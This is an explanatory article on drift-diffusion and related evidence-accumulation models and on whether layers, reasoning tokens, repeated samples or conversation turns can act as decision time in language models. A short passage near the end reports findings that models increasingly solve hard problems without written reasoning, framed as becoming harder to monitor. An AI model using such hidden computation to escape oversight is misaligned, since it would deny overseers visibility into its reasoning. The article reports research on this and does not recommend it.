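# Sequential Sampling Models Applied to Language Model Choices

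## How sequential sampling models explain a choice and the time it takes

Sequential sampling models, also called evidence-accumulation models, are mathematical models of decision-making. They describe a choice as the result of noisy evidence that accumulates over time until it reaches a threshold. This one process explains both which option a person picks and how long the person takes to pick it. Psychologists have built such models since the 1960s, mostly for quick decisions between two options. The best known is the drift-diffusion model. Researchers have recently begun to apply it and related models to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, hoping to describe how they settle on an answer and how firmly. Sequential sampling models came out of experiments on people, where their parts have a definite meaning.

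In a typical experiment, a person watches a patch of moving dots. Some of the dots drift together to the left or right, the rest move at random, and the person presses one of two keys to report the direction. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, gave this task to fifteen students, with 960 trials each. When half of the dots moved together, the students were right 94 per cent of the time and took about 550 milliseconds. When only one in twenty did, the students were right 58 per cent of the time and took about 660 milliseconds. Most response times fell close together, but a minority were much longer. Difficulty mainly affected these slow responses, shifting the slow end of the distribution by as much as 300 milliseconds between the easiest and hardest trials, and the fast end by less than 40.

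### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model reduces the judgment to one running total, x, which is the evidence for one direction minus the evidence for the other. The total starts somewhere between two boundaries, +a and −a, one for each response. In every short interval dt it changes by

dx = v dt + s dW

The first term is a steady push whose size and direction are given by v, the drift rate. The second term is noise, where dW is a new random draw at each step from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance dt, and s scales the noise. The person gives one answer when x reaches +a and the other when it reaches −a. Because of the noise, trials with the same drift rate end at different times, and x occasionally reaches the wrong boundary, producing an error. The response time is the time x takes to reach a boundary plus a non-decision time, which is the time spent seeing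 the dots and pressing the key.

Drift rate represents the quality of the evidence. Ratcliff and McKoon let only the drift rate vary across the six difficulty levels of the dot task, and the model still reproduced the accuracy and the full distribution of response times at each level. The fitted drift rate rose almost in proportion to the share of dots moving together.

The boundary stands for caution. In a second experiment, fourteen students were told to do the task as fast as possible in some blocks and as accurately as possible in others. The accuracy instruction slowed the median response by 120 to 200 milliseconds and raised accuracy by at most six percentage points. The model accounted for both effects with a wider boundary and unchanged drift rates.

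A starting point closer to one boundary represents a bias towards that answer. In a third experiment, Ratcliff and McKoon told students that three quarters of the trials in a block would go one way. The fitted starting point moved towards the boundary for the likelier answer, to about a third of the way across from it. A bias could instead affect the drift rate, by changing how the person reads the evidence. Researchers can tell the two apart from response times, because a shifted starting point speeds up even the quickest responses (here by up to 100 milliseconds), while a biased drift rate mainly changes the slow ones.

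Non-decision time was estimated at 418 milliseconds in the first experiment, which leaves only about 130 to 240 milliseconds of the average response for deciding.

Each manipulation changed the parameter it should have changed and left the others mostly unchanged, which is good evidence for these readings. However, Ratcliff and McKoon fitted the model to averages over students, and in the third experiment it did not accurately predict the times of the slowest errors.

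Evidence has no natural unit. Doubling v, a and s together changes nothing that anyone could observe, so researchers fix one of them, usually s. With s = 1 and a start midway between the boundaries, accuracy and average time have short formulas, which Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give in a slightly different notation:

probability correct = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va))

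mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(va)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. With a drift rate of 0.5 and the boundary at 1, the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73, and the mean decision time is 2 × tanh(0.5), or 0.92. Moving the boundary to 2 raises accuracy to 0.88 but more than triples the time, to 3.05. This is the speed-accuracy trade-off. Moving the boundary again, to 3, adds less accuracy and more time than the previous step did, bringing accuracy to 0.95 and the time to 5.43.

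If the evidence is better instead, with a drift rate of 1 and the boundary back at 1, accuracy is again 0.88, but the mean time is only 0.76. Accuracy depends only on the product of v and a, so someone who sees only the choices cannot tell a cautious chooser with poor evidence from a hasty one with good evidence. Response times separate the two. Much of the model's use in psychology depends on this, and any substitute for response time in a language model must also separate these cases.

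Converted to these units, Ratcliff and McKoon's estimated boundary was 0.55 under the speed instruction and 0.76 under the accuracy instruction, and the estimated drift rate for the clearest dots in that experiment was 2.06 per second. With these values, the formulas give accuracies of 0.90 and 0.96 and decision times of 0.21 and 0.34 seconds. These differences are close in size to the effects the students showed.

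### The sequential probability ratio test

The model also has an origin in statistics, where George Barnard and Abraham Wald independently developed the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) during the Second World War. The SPRT is a rule for deciding between two hypotheses when observations arrive one at a time. For each observation, the statistician divides its probability under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running sum. The statistician accepts the first hypothesis if the sum rises above an upper limit, accepts the second if it falls below a lower limit, and otherwise takes another observation.

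Suppose a coin lands heads either 60 per cent of the time or 40 per cent of the time, and both are equally likely beforehand. Each head adds log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, to the log odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail subtracts the same amount. Someone who wants to be right at least 95 per cent of the time needs odds of 19 to 1, or log odds of 2.94 in either direction, and can stop when one side leads by eight. That takes 37 tosses on average and gives an accuracy of 96 per cent. Fixing the number of tosses in advance would require about twice as many for the same accuracy. The sequential method needs fewer because it stops early when one side quickly builds a large enough lead.

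The drift-diffusion model is the same procedure with observations that are very small and very frequent. Let the two hypotheses be that the drift rate is +v or −v. Over a short interval the change dx then has a normal distribution with variance s² dt and with mean +v dt under the one hypothesis and −v dt under the other. Writing out the two normal densities and taking the logarithm of their ratio, the squared terms cancel and what remains is

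log-likelihood ratio of dx = 2v dx / s²

The running total x, multiplied by a constant, is therefore the running sum of the SPRT, and stopping at +a means stopping when the log-likelihood ratio reaches 2va/s². At that point the odds of being right are exp(2va/s²) to 1. The accuracy formula above expresses these odds as a probability. With a drift rate of 0.5 and a boundary of 1, the person stops at odds of 2.7 to 1, or an accuracy of 0.73.

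Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Applied to the drift-diffusion model, the theorem means that no other way of using the same evidence reaches a given accuracy in a shorter average time. The theorem doesn't specify what accuracy to aim for. Bogacz and colleagues showed that when taking longer is a disadvantage, for instance because a person earns a reward per correct answer and wants as many rewards per minute as possible, exactly one boundary is best, and that it depends on the task. They also considered the case in which an experimenter demands an answer at a fixed moment, where the best response is the option the total evidence favors at that moment.

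The theorem holds for two fully specified hypotheses and observations that are independent and come from one unchanging source. *A Normative Theory of Decision Making From Multiple Stimuli* (Shvartsman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that most decisions outside the laboratory break those conditions. There may be many hypotheses, the evidence may change while the person decides, and the person may not know how probable an observation is under each hypothesis. The stopping rule can still be close to optimal with several hypotheses when errors are rare. It can perform arbitrarily badly if an adversary selects the evidence. These conditions matter for engineers who use the SPRT to decide how many answers to draw from a language model, because answers from one model need not be independent evidence about the truth.

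### Slow errors and fast errors

In its simplest form, the drift-diffusion model wrongly predicts that correct and incorrect answers have the same distribution of response times.

Correct answers and errors have the same distribution of times, and so the same average, because every path to the correct boundary has a mirror image that reaches the wrong boundary after the same time. The mirror image runs against the drift, so it is less probable than the original by a factor of exp(2va/s²), regardless of how long the path takes. With a drift rate of 0.5 and a boundary of 1, correct answers outnumber errors by 2.7 to 1 among both the fastest and the slowest responses.

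People rarely behave like this. Their errors tend to be slower than their correct answers when the task is hard and the instructions stress accuracy, and faster when the task is easy and the instructions stress speed. *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling* (Boag et al., 2025) lists this asymmetry among the field's benchmark findings, along with the speed-accuracy trade-off and the long right tail of response times. For decades, most models could produce either slow errors or fast errors, but very few could produce both.

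In *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions* (1998), Ratcliff and Rouder showed that variability between trials, such as fluctuations in a person's attention or memory, is enough to make errors slower than correct answers on average. Their example for slow errors mixes equal numbers of two kinds of trial. On good trials, the drift rate is high, the person is right 95 per cent of the time, and responses take 400 milliseconds. On poor trials, the drift rate is lower, the person is right 80 per cent of the time, and responses take 600 milliseconds. Errors and correct answers are equally fast within each kind, but four fifths of the errors come from the poor trials, so errors average 560 milliseconds and correct answers 491.

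Fast errors occur because the starting point varies from trial to trial. On some trials the total starts near the wrong boundary, perhaps because the person began accumulating noise before the stimulus appeared. The process ends at the wrong boundary most often on these trials, and it gets there quickly because the distance is short. When speed matters, the boundaries are close together, so the same variation in starting point covers more of the distance between them and fast errors are more common than slow ones. Slow errors become more common again when the boundaries are far apart, because the variation then matters less.

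Ratcliff and Rouder tested the combination on three people who judged the brightness of patterns for 8,160 trials each. Under accuracy instructions, one of them took about 450 milliseconds for correct answers on the easiest patterns and 350 to 400 for errors. On harder patterns, errors were slower than correct answers, at 900 to 1,000 milliseconds compared with 750 to 850. The model reproduced this reversal with a single set of variability parameters for each person. Researchers estimate these parameters less precisely than the others because the estimates depend on the times of errors, which are few. The extended model fits people better, but it is no longer derived from the best procedure, so it doesn't inherit the optimality of the SPRT.

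### Races, leaks and shrinking boundaries

A single total between two boundaries works only for choices between two options. A race model can handle more because it gives each option its own accumulator, which gathers evidence for that option. The first accumulator to reach its threshold determines the response and its time. In the simplest race, the accumulators do not affect each other, so one with strong support ends the race even if its rival has nearly as much. Bogacz and colleagues compared six models of two-way choice and found that this was the only one that no choice of parameters reduces to the drift-diffusion model. It therefore needs more time than the drift-diffusion model to reach the same accuracy.

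The leaky competing accumulator, which Usher and McClelland (2001) proposed in *The time course of perceptual choice*, adds two processes that are common in networks of neurons. Each accumulator loses part of its content over time, and each suppresses the other. In the simplified version that Bogacz and colleagues analysed, the first of two accumulators changes by

dy₁ = (−k y₁ − w y₂ + I₁) dt + s dW₁

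where I₁ is the incoming evidence for the first option, k the rate of leakage and w the strength of suppression. The second accumulator obeys the same equation with the labels exchanged. Subtracting one from the other shows that the difference between them grows or decays at the rate w − k. If leakage is the stronger, early evidence fades and the latest evidence counts most. If suppression is the stronger, an early lead feeds on itself and the first evidence counts most. When they are equal the difference neither fades nor feeds on itself, and it follows the drift-diffusion equation. The order in which evidence arrives can thus reveal something about the mechanism, which an average accuracy cannot.

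*The simplest complete model of choice response time* (Brown and Heathcote, 2008) instead removes components from earlier models. Its linear ballistic accumulator has no leakage, no suppression and no noise during the decision. At the start of a trial, each accumulator draws a random starting amount and a random speed, then rises in a straight line. The time to the threshold is the remaining distance divided by the speed. If the threshold is 1, an accumulator that starts at 0.2 and rises by 2 per second gets there in 0.4 seconds, before a rival that starts at 0.5 and rises by 1 per second, which would take 0.5 seconds. An error occurs when the random draws let the wrong accumulator reach the threshold first. The model has exact formulas for any number of options, and Brown and Heathcote found that it described five published data sets well, including the fast and slow errors.

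This model places all of the randomness between decisions, whereas the drift-diffusion model places much of it inside each decision, as a noisy path. Both fit the same kind of data, so a good fit to choices and times is weak evidence about where the randomness comes from. Brain recordings help somewhat. In monkeys that judge moving dots with an eye movement, certain neurons fire faster and faster as the decision goes on, and the moment their firing reaches a fixed level predicts the response.

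In the models so far, the amount of evidence a person requires stays the same throughout a trial. With collapsing boundaries, it falls as time passes. This is the better policy when easy and hard trials are mixed, because a total that has stayed near zero for a long time suggests that the trial is hard and that waiting longer will help little. A deadline also favours collapsing boundaries. They produce slow errors even without variability between trials, because late responses rest on less evidence than early ones. Whether people work this way is unsettled. Some comparisons of fit favour collapsing boundaries, while others find no real gain over fixed ones. The rate of collapse is also hard to estimate, because a change in the non-decision time can imitate it. In the dot task, some monkeys produced nearly symmetric distributions of response times, which are consistent with a growing urgency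 to respond, but Ratcliff and McKoon's student participants produced the usual long tail.

Most of these variants remain in use. In *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) trained one neural network to estimate the parameters of several families of models and applied it to existing human data. The drift-diffusion model, fitted to 72 people judging whether statements were true, reproduced the pattern of choices but missed the response times by 110 milliseconds on average, mostly by predicting times that were too short. A racing version, fitted to 149 people doing the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells another colour, missed by 15 milliseconds. The tasks differ, so these errors don't show which model is better, but the first result shows that a model can reproduce the pattern of choices and still be noticeably off on the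 times.

This success is limited to a narrow class of decisions. Ratcliff and McKoon restrict the model to single-stage choices with average times below about 1 to 1.5 seconds, which excludes, for example, reasoning tasks. Ratcliff and Rouder had given a reason for such a limit ten years earlier. They suggested that a long decision is probably a series of attempts, in which the person reaches no conclusion, or has too little confidence in it, and tries again with different information or a different standard. Researchers have since extended the framework to slower choices and to tasks with conflicting cues, but the original warning still applies to treating pages of written reasoning as one long diffusion process.

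### What a language model computes

A large language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes which token is likely to come next, adds one token to the text, and starts again with the longer text. A long answer takes many hundreds of these steps.

To generate each token, the model passes the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. It represents each token in the text as a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to that list using information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, an output step turns the list at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, which may contain a hundred thousand tokens or more. Most models use the same number of layers for every token, whether the question is easy or hard.

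The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over all tokens, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. If only two answers are in play, say "A" and "B" in a multiple-choice question, the outcome depends solely on the difference between their logits, the logit margin:

probability of A = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin / T))

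T is the temperature, a number the user or developer sets. At a temperature of 1, a margin of 1 gives answer A a probability of 0.73. Halving the temperature raises that probability to 0.88. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the higher-scoring answer every time. Apart from small numerical differences between runs, the same text yields the same logits, and randomness enters only when the program draws a token from these probabilities.

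The formula has the same S-shaped curve as the accuracy formula of the drift-diffusion model, and with these numbers it even gives the same values. This resemblance proves little, because many quite different mechanisms produce such a curve. Also, widening the boundary in the drift-diffusion model to go from 0.73 to 0.88 makes the decision take longer, whereas lowering the temperature adds no time.

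Reasoning models are language models trained, largely by rewarding correct final answers, to write a reasoning trace before they answer. In the trace, the model may work through a calculation, try another approach or recheck an earlier step. The model computes each new token from the text so far, including the trace, so an intermediate result can influence what follows. The number of tokens in the trace, called its reasoning length, may be a few dozen for one question and tens of thousands for another.

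## What could count as decision time in a language model

A language model's direct answer has a probability but no decision time, because the choice depends on a single forward pass, which is one run of the text through all the layers. The pass ends after the last layer whether or not the computation has settled on an answer. According to *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a forward pass has no way to halt on a condition that depends on the input. It carries out a fixed series of operations, so it cannot keep searching until it finds something.

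### Why choice probabilities are not enough

In the earlier example, a cautious chooser with weak evidence (drift rate 0.5, boundary 2) and a hasty one with strong evidence (drift rate 1, boundary 1) were each right 88 per cent of the time, but the cautious one took 3.05 units of time on average and the hasty one took 0.76.

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) shows how to recover both the drift rate v and the boundary a from accuracy and average time. If each correct choice scores +1 and each error scores −1, the average score here is 0.88 − 0.12, or 0.76. In the drift-diffusion model, the average score divided by the average time equals v/a, which is 0.25 for the first chooser and 1 for the second. The log odds of a correct choice equal 2va, which is 2 for both choosers, so va is 1. Multiplying va by v/a gives v²,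 and dividing va by v/a gives a². For the first chooser these are 0.25 and 4, which recovers its drift rate of 0.5 and boundary of 2.

Without response times, the model reduces to logistic regression, the standard statistical model of two-way choice. When Echenique and colleagues modeled people's choices between rewards at different dates, adding response times improved the predictions and changed the estimate of how patient people were.

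A researcher can convert the logit margin into a predicted decision time only by assuming a boundary. At a temperature of 1, a margin of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, which again fixes only the product va. The predicted decision time is then 0.76 with a boundary of 1 and 3.05 with a boundary of 2, so the calculation needs the quantity that a response time should reveal. Temperature cannot replace the boundary, because it imitates only the boundary's effect on choices. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) shows that, in a model of people learning from rewards, the sensitivity of a softmax rule is proportional to the boundary.

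### Four candidate clocks

A quantity must meet several requirements to count as decision time. It must vary from one question to the next, and it must end when the decision process finishes, not at a preset limit. Evidence must accumulate during that time, and the accumulation must be noisy, because in the drift-diffusion model noise produces both the errors and the spread of times for a single question. Four quantities are plausible candidates.

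| Clock | Does it vary by question? | Does the decision end it? | Does it carry the evidence? | Is there noise within it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Not in a standard model; in some looped models | Only with a learned stopping rule | Yes, in the numbers that pass between layers | Almost none |
| Reasoning tokens | Yes | Usually, unless a token limit does | Yes, but not in a form that gives a readable total | Yes, from the draw of each token |
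| Repeated samples | Only with a stopping rule | No, an outside program does | Evidence of the model's usual answer, not directly of the truth | Yes, between samples |
| Turns with new evidence | Only if the model may stop early | Only if the model may stop early | Yes, and the experimenter can know its strength | Yes, in the evidence itself |

### Layers

Layers are the closest thing to time within a single answer. Researchers can read a provisional answer from the middle layers, but experiments have to establish whether that answer builds up gradually. Researchers can also record the first layer at which the provisional answer reaches a given probability. However, that probability is a boundary set by the researchers, and the model still runs the remaining layers after reaching it.

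Looped language models relax this limit by running the same block of layers several times. Part of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses this design, also called recurrent depth, according to Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (2026). OpenAI says it limited how far the model uses the design. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the computational depth of current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*.

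The number of repetitions in a looped model can measure decision time only if it depends on the text. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) considers both a preset number of repetitions for every token and a learned gate that can stop early. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) explain the usual stopping rule in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* After each repetition, a small extra layer called a halting head gives the probability that the token should stop there. The program adds up these probabilities and stops when the total reaches a threshold, such as 90 per cent.

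This resembles accumulation to a boundary, but the total is stopping probability, which can only rise, rather than evidence for one answer over another. The number of repetitions may also vary little. Wu and colleagues trained models with up to eight repetitions, and under one common training method the heads predicted fewer than four on average, but the tokens ran for 7.6 to 7.9. In one illustration, the expected stopping point is 3.7, but 18 per cent of the probability falls on the eighth repetition, so the total is only 82 per cent after the seventh and the token runs to the end. A different training method, with a strong penalty for late stopping and a lower threshold, brought the average down to about three. Even so, a count of at most eight repetitions can give only a coarse picture of response times.

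Other looped models stop once their internal numbers or predictions change little from one repetition to the next. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes this as one of several stopping signals. The rule tests stability rather than the amount of evidence, so a model stuck at even odds between two answers could stop as early as one that is nearly certain.

### Reasoning tokens

Reasoning length meets more of the requirements for a decision time. It varies widely between questions, and the model normally ends its reasoning by producing an end marker. If a developer sets a token limit, the limit may end the reasoning instead, as when an experimenter demands an answer at a fixed time.

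The reasoning trace also contributes to the decision. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) used 738 items from real tasks to test models that decide in one forward pass. It sorted the items by how many reasoning tokens another model, Qwen3.8-27B, needed to answer them. The one-pass models did well on items that needed no reasoning and made most of their errors on items that did, where the models with 27 billion parameters got 62 to 70 per cent right. On these tasks, it made almost no difference whether a one-pass model was built from a network already trained to reason. The two versions scored 87.2 and 87.4 per cent with 4 billion parameters, and both scored 90.1 per cent with 9 billion. This suggests that the benefit comes from writing the intermediate steps, and that training a model to write them does not give it the same benefit when it decides in one forward pass.

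A token count does not measure evidence, because it can rise without the model writing down any intermediate result. Developers can add filler tokens chosen in advance, such as a row of dots. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) points out that the extra computation still happens inside one forward pass over the longer text.

A subtler problem is that a fit to accuracy and length cannot distinguish a wordier style from greater caution (a wider boundary) combined with weaker evidence (a lower drift rate). Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, notes that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80 per cent more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, according to 华尔街见闻. Suppose that both models made two-way choices by diffusion, with equal accuracy and with tokens as time. The fit would give Luna a boundary 34 per cent wider and a drift rate 25 per cent lower, since the square root of 1.8 is about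 1.34. It would give the same two numbers if both models went through exactly the same process and Luna merely spread each step over 1.8 times as many tokens, because changing the unit of time in this way multiplies the boundary by the square root of 1.8 and divides the drift rate by it.

Comparisons within one model are safer if a step takes about as many tokens in each condition. They still have to account for text that plays no part in the decision, such as a restatement of the question. If the chooser with strong evidence and little caution added 2.29 units of such text to every answer, its average time would rise from 0.76 to 3.05, and it would look like the cautious chooser on averages alone. In human experiments, researchers estimate this non-decision time from the whole distribution of response times, especially the fastest responses.

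### Repeated samples and turns

A program can ask a language model the same question many times and count the answers. Suppose the model answers "A" 60 per cent of the time and "B" 40 per cent. Each sample is then like a toss of the coin in the earlier example, and a program that stops when one answer leads by eight needs 37 samples on average. The drift rate depends on the model's answer probabilities, while the engineer sets the boundary. The level of caution is therefore known without inference, but it describes the program rather than the model.

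The samples are also evidence about which answer the model gives more often, rather than which answer is correct. A lead of eight for "A" makes it very likely that "A" is the more frequent answer, but if the model has learned something false, "A" may still be wrong. Further samples won't correct that error, because they only average out the randomness in token choice.

Counting turns is closer to the original statistical test. An experimenter can send evidence one message at a time and ask for an answer after each. With coin tosses or similar material, the experimenter knows how strongly each piece favours each hypothesis, which is rarely true of a sentence in a reasoning trace. The number of pieces is a real response time only if the model can choose between answering and requesting another piece. The strength of the evidence when it answers then gives an estimate of the boundary. If the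 experimenter decides how many pieces to send, the model only updates its answer and has no decision time. Turns are also a well-defined unit, because a wordy model and a terse one receive the same evidence per turn.

### Seconds

The most literal counterpart of response time is the number of seconds a user waits, but this latency depends mainly on the length of the text, the hardware and the number of other users. A standard model does essentially the same amount of computation for two direct answers of equal length to prompts of equal length, so a difference in latency between them is due more to the server than to the question.

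Looped models do not fully escape this objection, because servers process many texts together in a batch. An easy token can finish early, but the batch has to wait for its slowest token, so the time an easy token takes depends partly on the other texts in the batch. In one of the models of Wu and colleagues, the average token stopped after 2.8 repetitions, while a batch of 32 texts ran for 4.4.

Most of the response time in the dot experiments was also non-decision time, but Ratcliff and McKoon could still use response times because the rest varied systematically with difficulty. When a standard language model answers directly, no part of its response time varies this way once the effects of text length and hardware are subtracted. A reasoning model's remaining time depends mostly on the number of tokens it generates, which researchers can count directly.

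### Where the randomness comes from

In the drift-diffusion model, noise enters at every instant. The version in *CogFormer* (2026) also lets the drift rate and non-decision time vary between trials. A direct answer from a language model involves only one random draw, when the program picks the token.

The difference affects what extra time can achieve. With s = 1, after time t the drift has contributed vt to the total, while the noise has a typical size of √t. At a drift rate of 0.5, the drift contributes 0.5 after one unit of time, when the noise is typically 1, and 8 after sixteen units, when the noise is typically 4. Accumulating for longer therefore lets the signal outgrow the noise. Extra time does not reduce the randomness of a draw at the end in this way. With a margin of 2 and a temperature of 1, the model picks the lower-scoring answer 12 per cent of the time, however many layers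 contributed to that margin. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness, but no instruction can remove the randomness in a human participant's choices.

Even at a temperature of 1, a model may behave almost deterministically. In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) told models how many of ten coin tosses had come up heads and asked how many heads to expect in a hundred. They then used the predicted share to draw ten new tosses and asked again. If a model samples its estimate from a stable set of beliefs, the starting number should stop mattering after many rounds. If it scales up the share it has seen, chance eventually drives the sequence to all heads or all tails, and the starting number affects which one. GPT-4o mini followed the second pattern, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B followed the first. On a question about life expectancy, all the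 models behaved randomly. These models date from 2024, but the result shows that researchers have to measure randomness for each model and task rather than infer it from the temperature.

Reasoning traces come closer to diffusion, because the program draws every token at random and each draw affects what follows. But the drift-diffusion model assumes noise of constant size. In a trace, many draws have almost no effect because one continuation has nearly all the probability, while a few may determine which method the model tries or whether it corrects a mistake. One of these can change the outcome more than the hundreds of draws before it. A process with occasional large jumps may produce traces of similar average length to those from a diffusion process, even though the two processes are quite different.

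The linear ballistic accumulator, which varies randomly between decisions but not within them, may be a more natural starting point for direct answers. Different wordings of a question could stand in for its random starting points and speeds. Researchers studying language models have an advantage over psychologists because they can fix the random draws, rerun a trace from the middle, or sample the same question hundreds of times. Any claim about a distribution of decision times requires repeated sampling of the same question, because a single trace from each of many questions mixes the noise within a question with the differences between questions.

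### Computation that leaves no tokens

Counting tokens does not measure the computation inside each forward pass. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare a reasoning model to a person who is working on a problem at a whiteboard and whose memory is wiped every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board, think, and add one word. The board has to hold everything needed to continue, but it need not record the thinking. Similarly, the tokens carry all the information that passes from one step of a trace to the next, but most of the computation that produced them leaves no written record.

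The paper illustrates this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which each number depends on the earlier ones. A function that writes one number per call needs six calls to reach 42. Another function could work out two numbers per call, write only the second, and reach 42 in three calls. Measured in tokens, it would take half the time to get the same result. The written numbers could also be encoded, for example by adding 10 to each, and later calls could still use them. So the trace does carry the state of the process, as a sequential sampling model requires, but its sentences may not state the current balance of evidence, and its tokens may not each represent an equal amount of work.

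The hidden part of a model's computation can be large. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, measured which mathematics problems models can solve without writing any reasoning, grading the problems by how long they take people. Claude Opus 4.5 solved half of the problems that take 3.5 minutes, and the length of problem that models could solve half the time had been doubling every nine months. Repeating the problem in the prompt raised performance substantially, although it added no information. This is consistent with the theoretical limit on filler tokens, since a model can improve a good deal without exceeding what one pass allows. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that models increasingly solve hard problems without written reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) gives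 the Institute's estimate for GPT-6 Astra as problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 minutes for earlier models.

A capable language model can do some of its deciding within a forward pass, without adding tokens, so a sequential sampling model fitted to token counts misses part of the decision time. This is the opposite of the error caused by non-decision time, where tokens that restate the question are counted even though they involve no deciding. Many questions of quite different difficulty may then get very short traces, and trace length cannot rank them. The amount of missing time also changes between model generations, so a drop in reasoning length could mean stronger evidence per step, less caution, or more work per token.

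Measuring decision time from a zero point, where a model answers without written reasoning, takes care. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to show no working, but the models answered at length a third of the time. The most accurate of the 36 models in the study gained 2.7 percentage points from written reasoning compared with when it was asked to answer directly, but 16 points compared with when it was forced to. Flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off, which makes the comparison even harder.

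Measuring decision time in conversation turns avoids part of this difficulty, because a model cannot use evidence that the experimenter has not yet sent, however much it computes in a single pass.

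## How models weigh evidence that arrives piece by piece

An experimenter can give a language model evidence one message at a time, calculate what a perfect reasoner would conclude after each message, and compare the model's answers with those conclusions. Psychologists began doing this with people in the 1960s. They drew chips one by one from one of two bags with different mixtures of colours, and after each draw they asked participants how likely it was that the chips came from a particular bag.

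### The ideal integrator

A perfect reasoner adds up log-likelihood ratios, as the sequential probability ratio test does, but needs no stopping rule if someone else decides when the evidence ends. After n pieces of evidence x₁ to xₙ, the log odds of hypothesis 1 over hypothesis 2 are

log odds = log prior odds + Σ log [ P(xᵢ | H₁) / P(xᵢ | H₂) ]

Since the pieces of evidence are added together, their order makes no difference as long as they are independent and the source stays the same. If the source may change midway, older evidence should get less weight.

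Suppose five pieces of evidence of equal strength arrive in the order +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, where a positive number favours answer A. They sum to +1, so the ideal integrator picks A. If each item counts only 0.7 times as much as the next, the weights are 0.24, 0.34, 0.49, 0.7 and 1, the total is −0.63, and the choice changes to B. Giving late evidence too much weight is called recency. Giving early evidence too much weight is called primacy. If each item counts 1.3 times as much as the next, the total for this sequence is +4.4 and the answer is still A, but the same items in reverse order total −1.1 and the answer is B.

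An integration kernel measures these weights from behaviour. The experimenter shows many sequences in random order and fits the regression

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_T x_T + error

where xᵢ is the evidence at position i and y is the preference at the end. The weights w₁ to w_T are the kernel. A flat kernel matches the ideal integrator, a kernel that rises towards the end shows recency, and one that is highest at the start shows primacy. A person's response gives y only as one choice or the other. With a language model, the experimenter can use the logit margin, which also shows how strong the preference was.

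### Counting letters, one per turn

In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) measured such kernels in seven open models. The models saw one letter per conversational turn and had to say which of two target letters had appeared more often. The standard condition used 40 letters, 22 of one kind and 18 of the other. After every letter but the last, the experimenters inserted the reply "WAIT" on the model's behalf. At the last letter, the model either answered directly or reasoned first, and the conversation up to that point was the same in both cases. A single counter that goes up for one letter and down for the other solves the task and weights every position equally.

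Scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct letter, the direct answers were about as good as an uninformed guess, and worse in all but the two conditions with the most lopsided counts. This score penalises confident errors heavily, so it does not mean that exactly half the answers were wrong. The kernels had a small peak at the first letter, little weight in the middle and a steep rise at the end. Longer sequences made the answers worse, although the lead grew in proportion, from two letters in 20 to six in 60. A process that accumulates evidence without loss should benefit from a larger lead, but one that mostly registers the last few letters would gain little from the earlier ones.

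Reasoning improved the answers at every length and made the kernels nearly flat. The number of tokens it used rose steeply with the number of letters and only weakly with how close the two counts were. In the dot-motion experiments with people, the balance of the evidence determined how long a decision took. In the examples of written reasoning that Xue and colleagues examined, the models went back over the letters, wrote down intermediate counts and sometimes checked them. This may explain the difference, because a recount takes as many steps as there are letters, even if one letter is far ahead.

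It is tempting to conclude that direct answers come from a leaky accumulator, in which part of the total drains away at each step, and that reasoning stops the leak. Xue and colleagues warn against reading a kernel as an estimate of an internal accumulator. In a leaky accumulator, evidence that arrives at time t affects the total at the end, time T, in proportion to

w(t) × exp(−(T − t)/τ)

where w(t) is the weight the evidence receives on arrival and τ sets how long the total retains it. The kernel measures only the product. The weights 0.24, 0.34, 0.49, 0.7 and 1 from the earlier example could come from a total that loses 30 per cent at each step, or from a perfect memory that admits each new item more strongly than the last. They could also come from a model that keeps no running total and looks back over the conversation at the end, paying most attention to the latest messages.

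A language model can do the last of these because every letter remains in its context, whereas a person watching moving dots can't see the earlier ones again. The experimenters recorded attention, the numbers that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the current step. When the models answered, attention to the original letters was concentrated on the first and last letters, with or without reasoning. After reasoning, some attention also went to the written counts. This is consistent with the idea that reasoning builds a count that the model lacks when it answers directly. However, the experimenters did not test whether the model had already formed a running count before reasoning began, so reasoning might instead help it read out that count.

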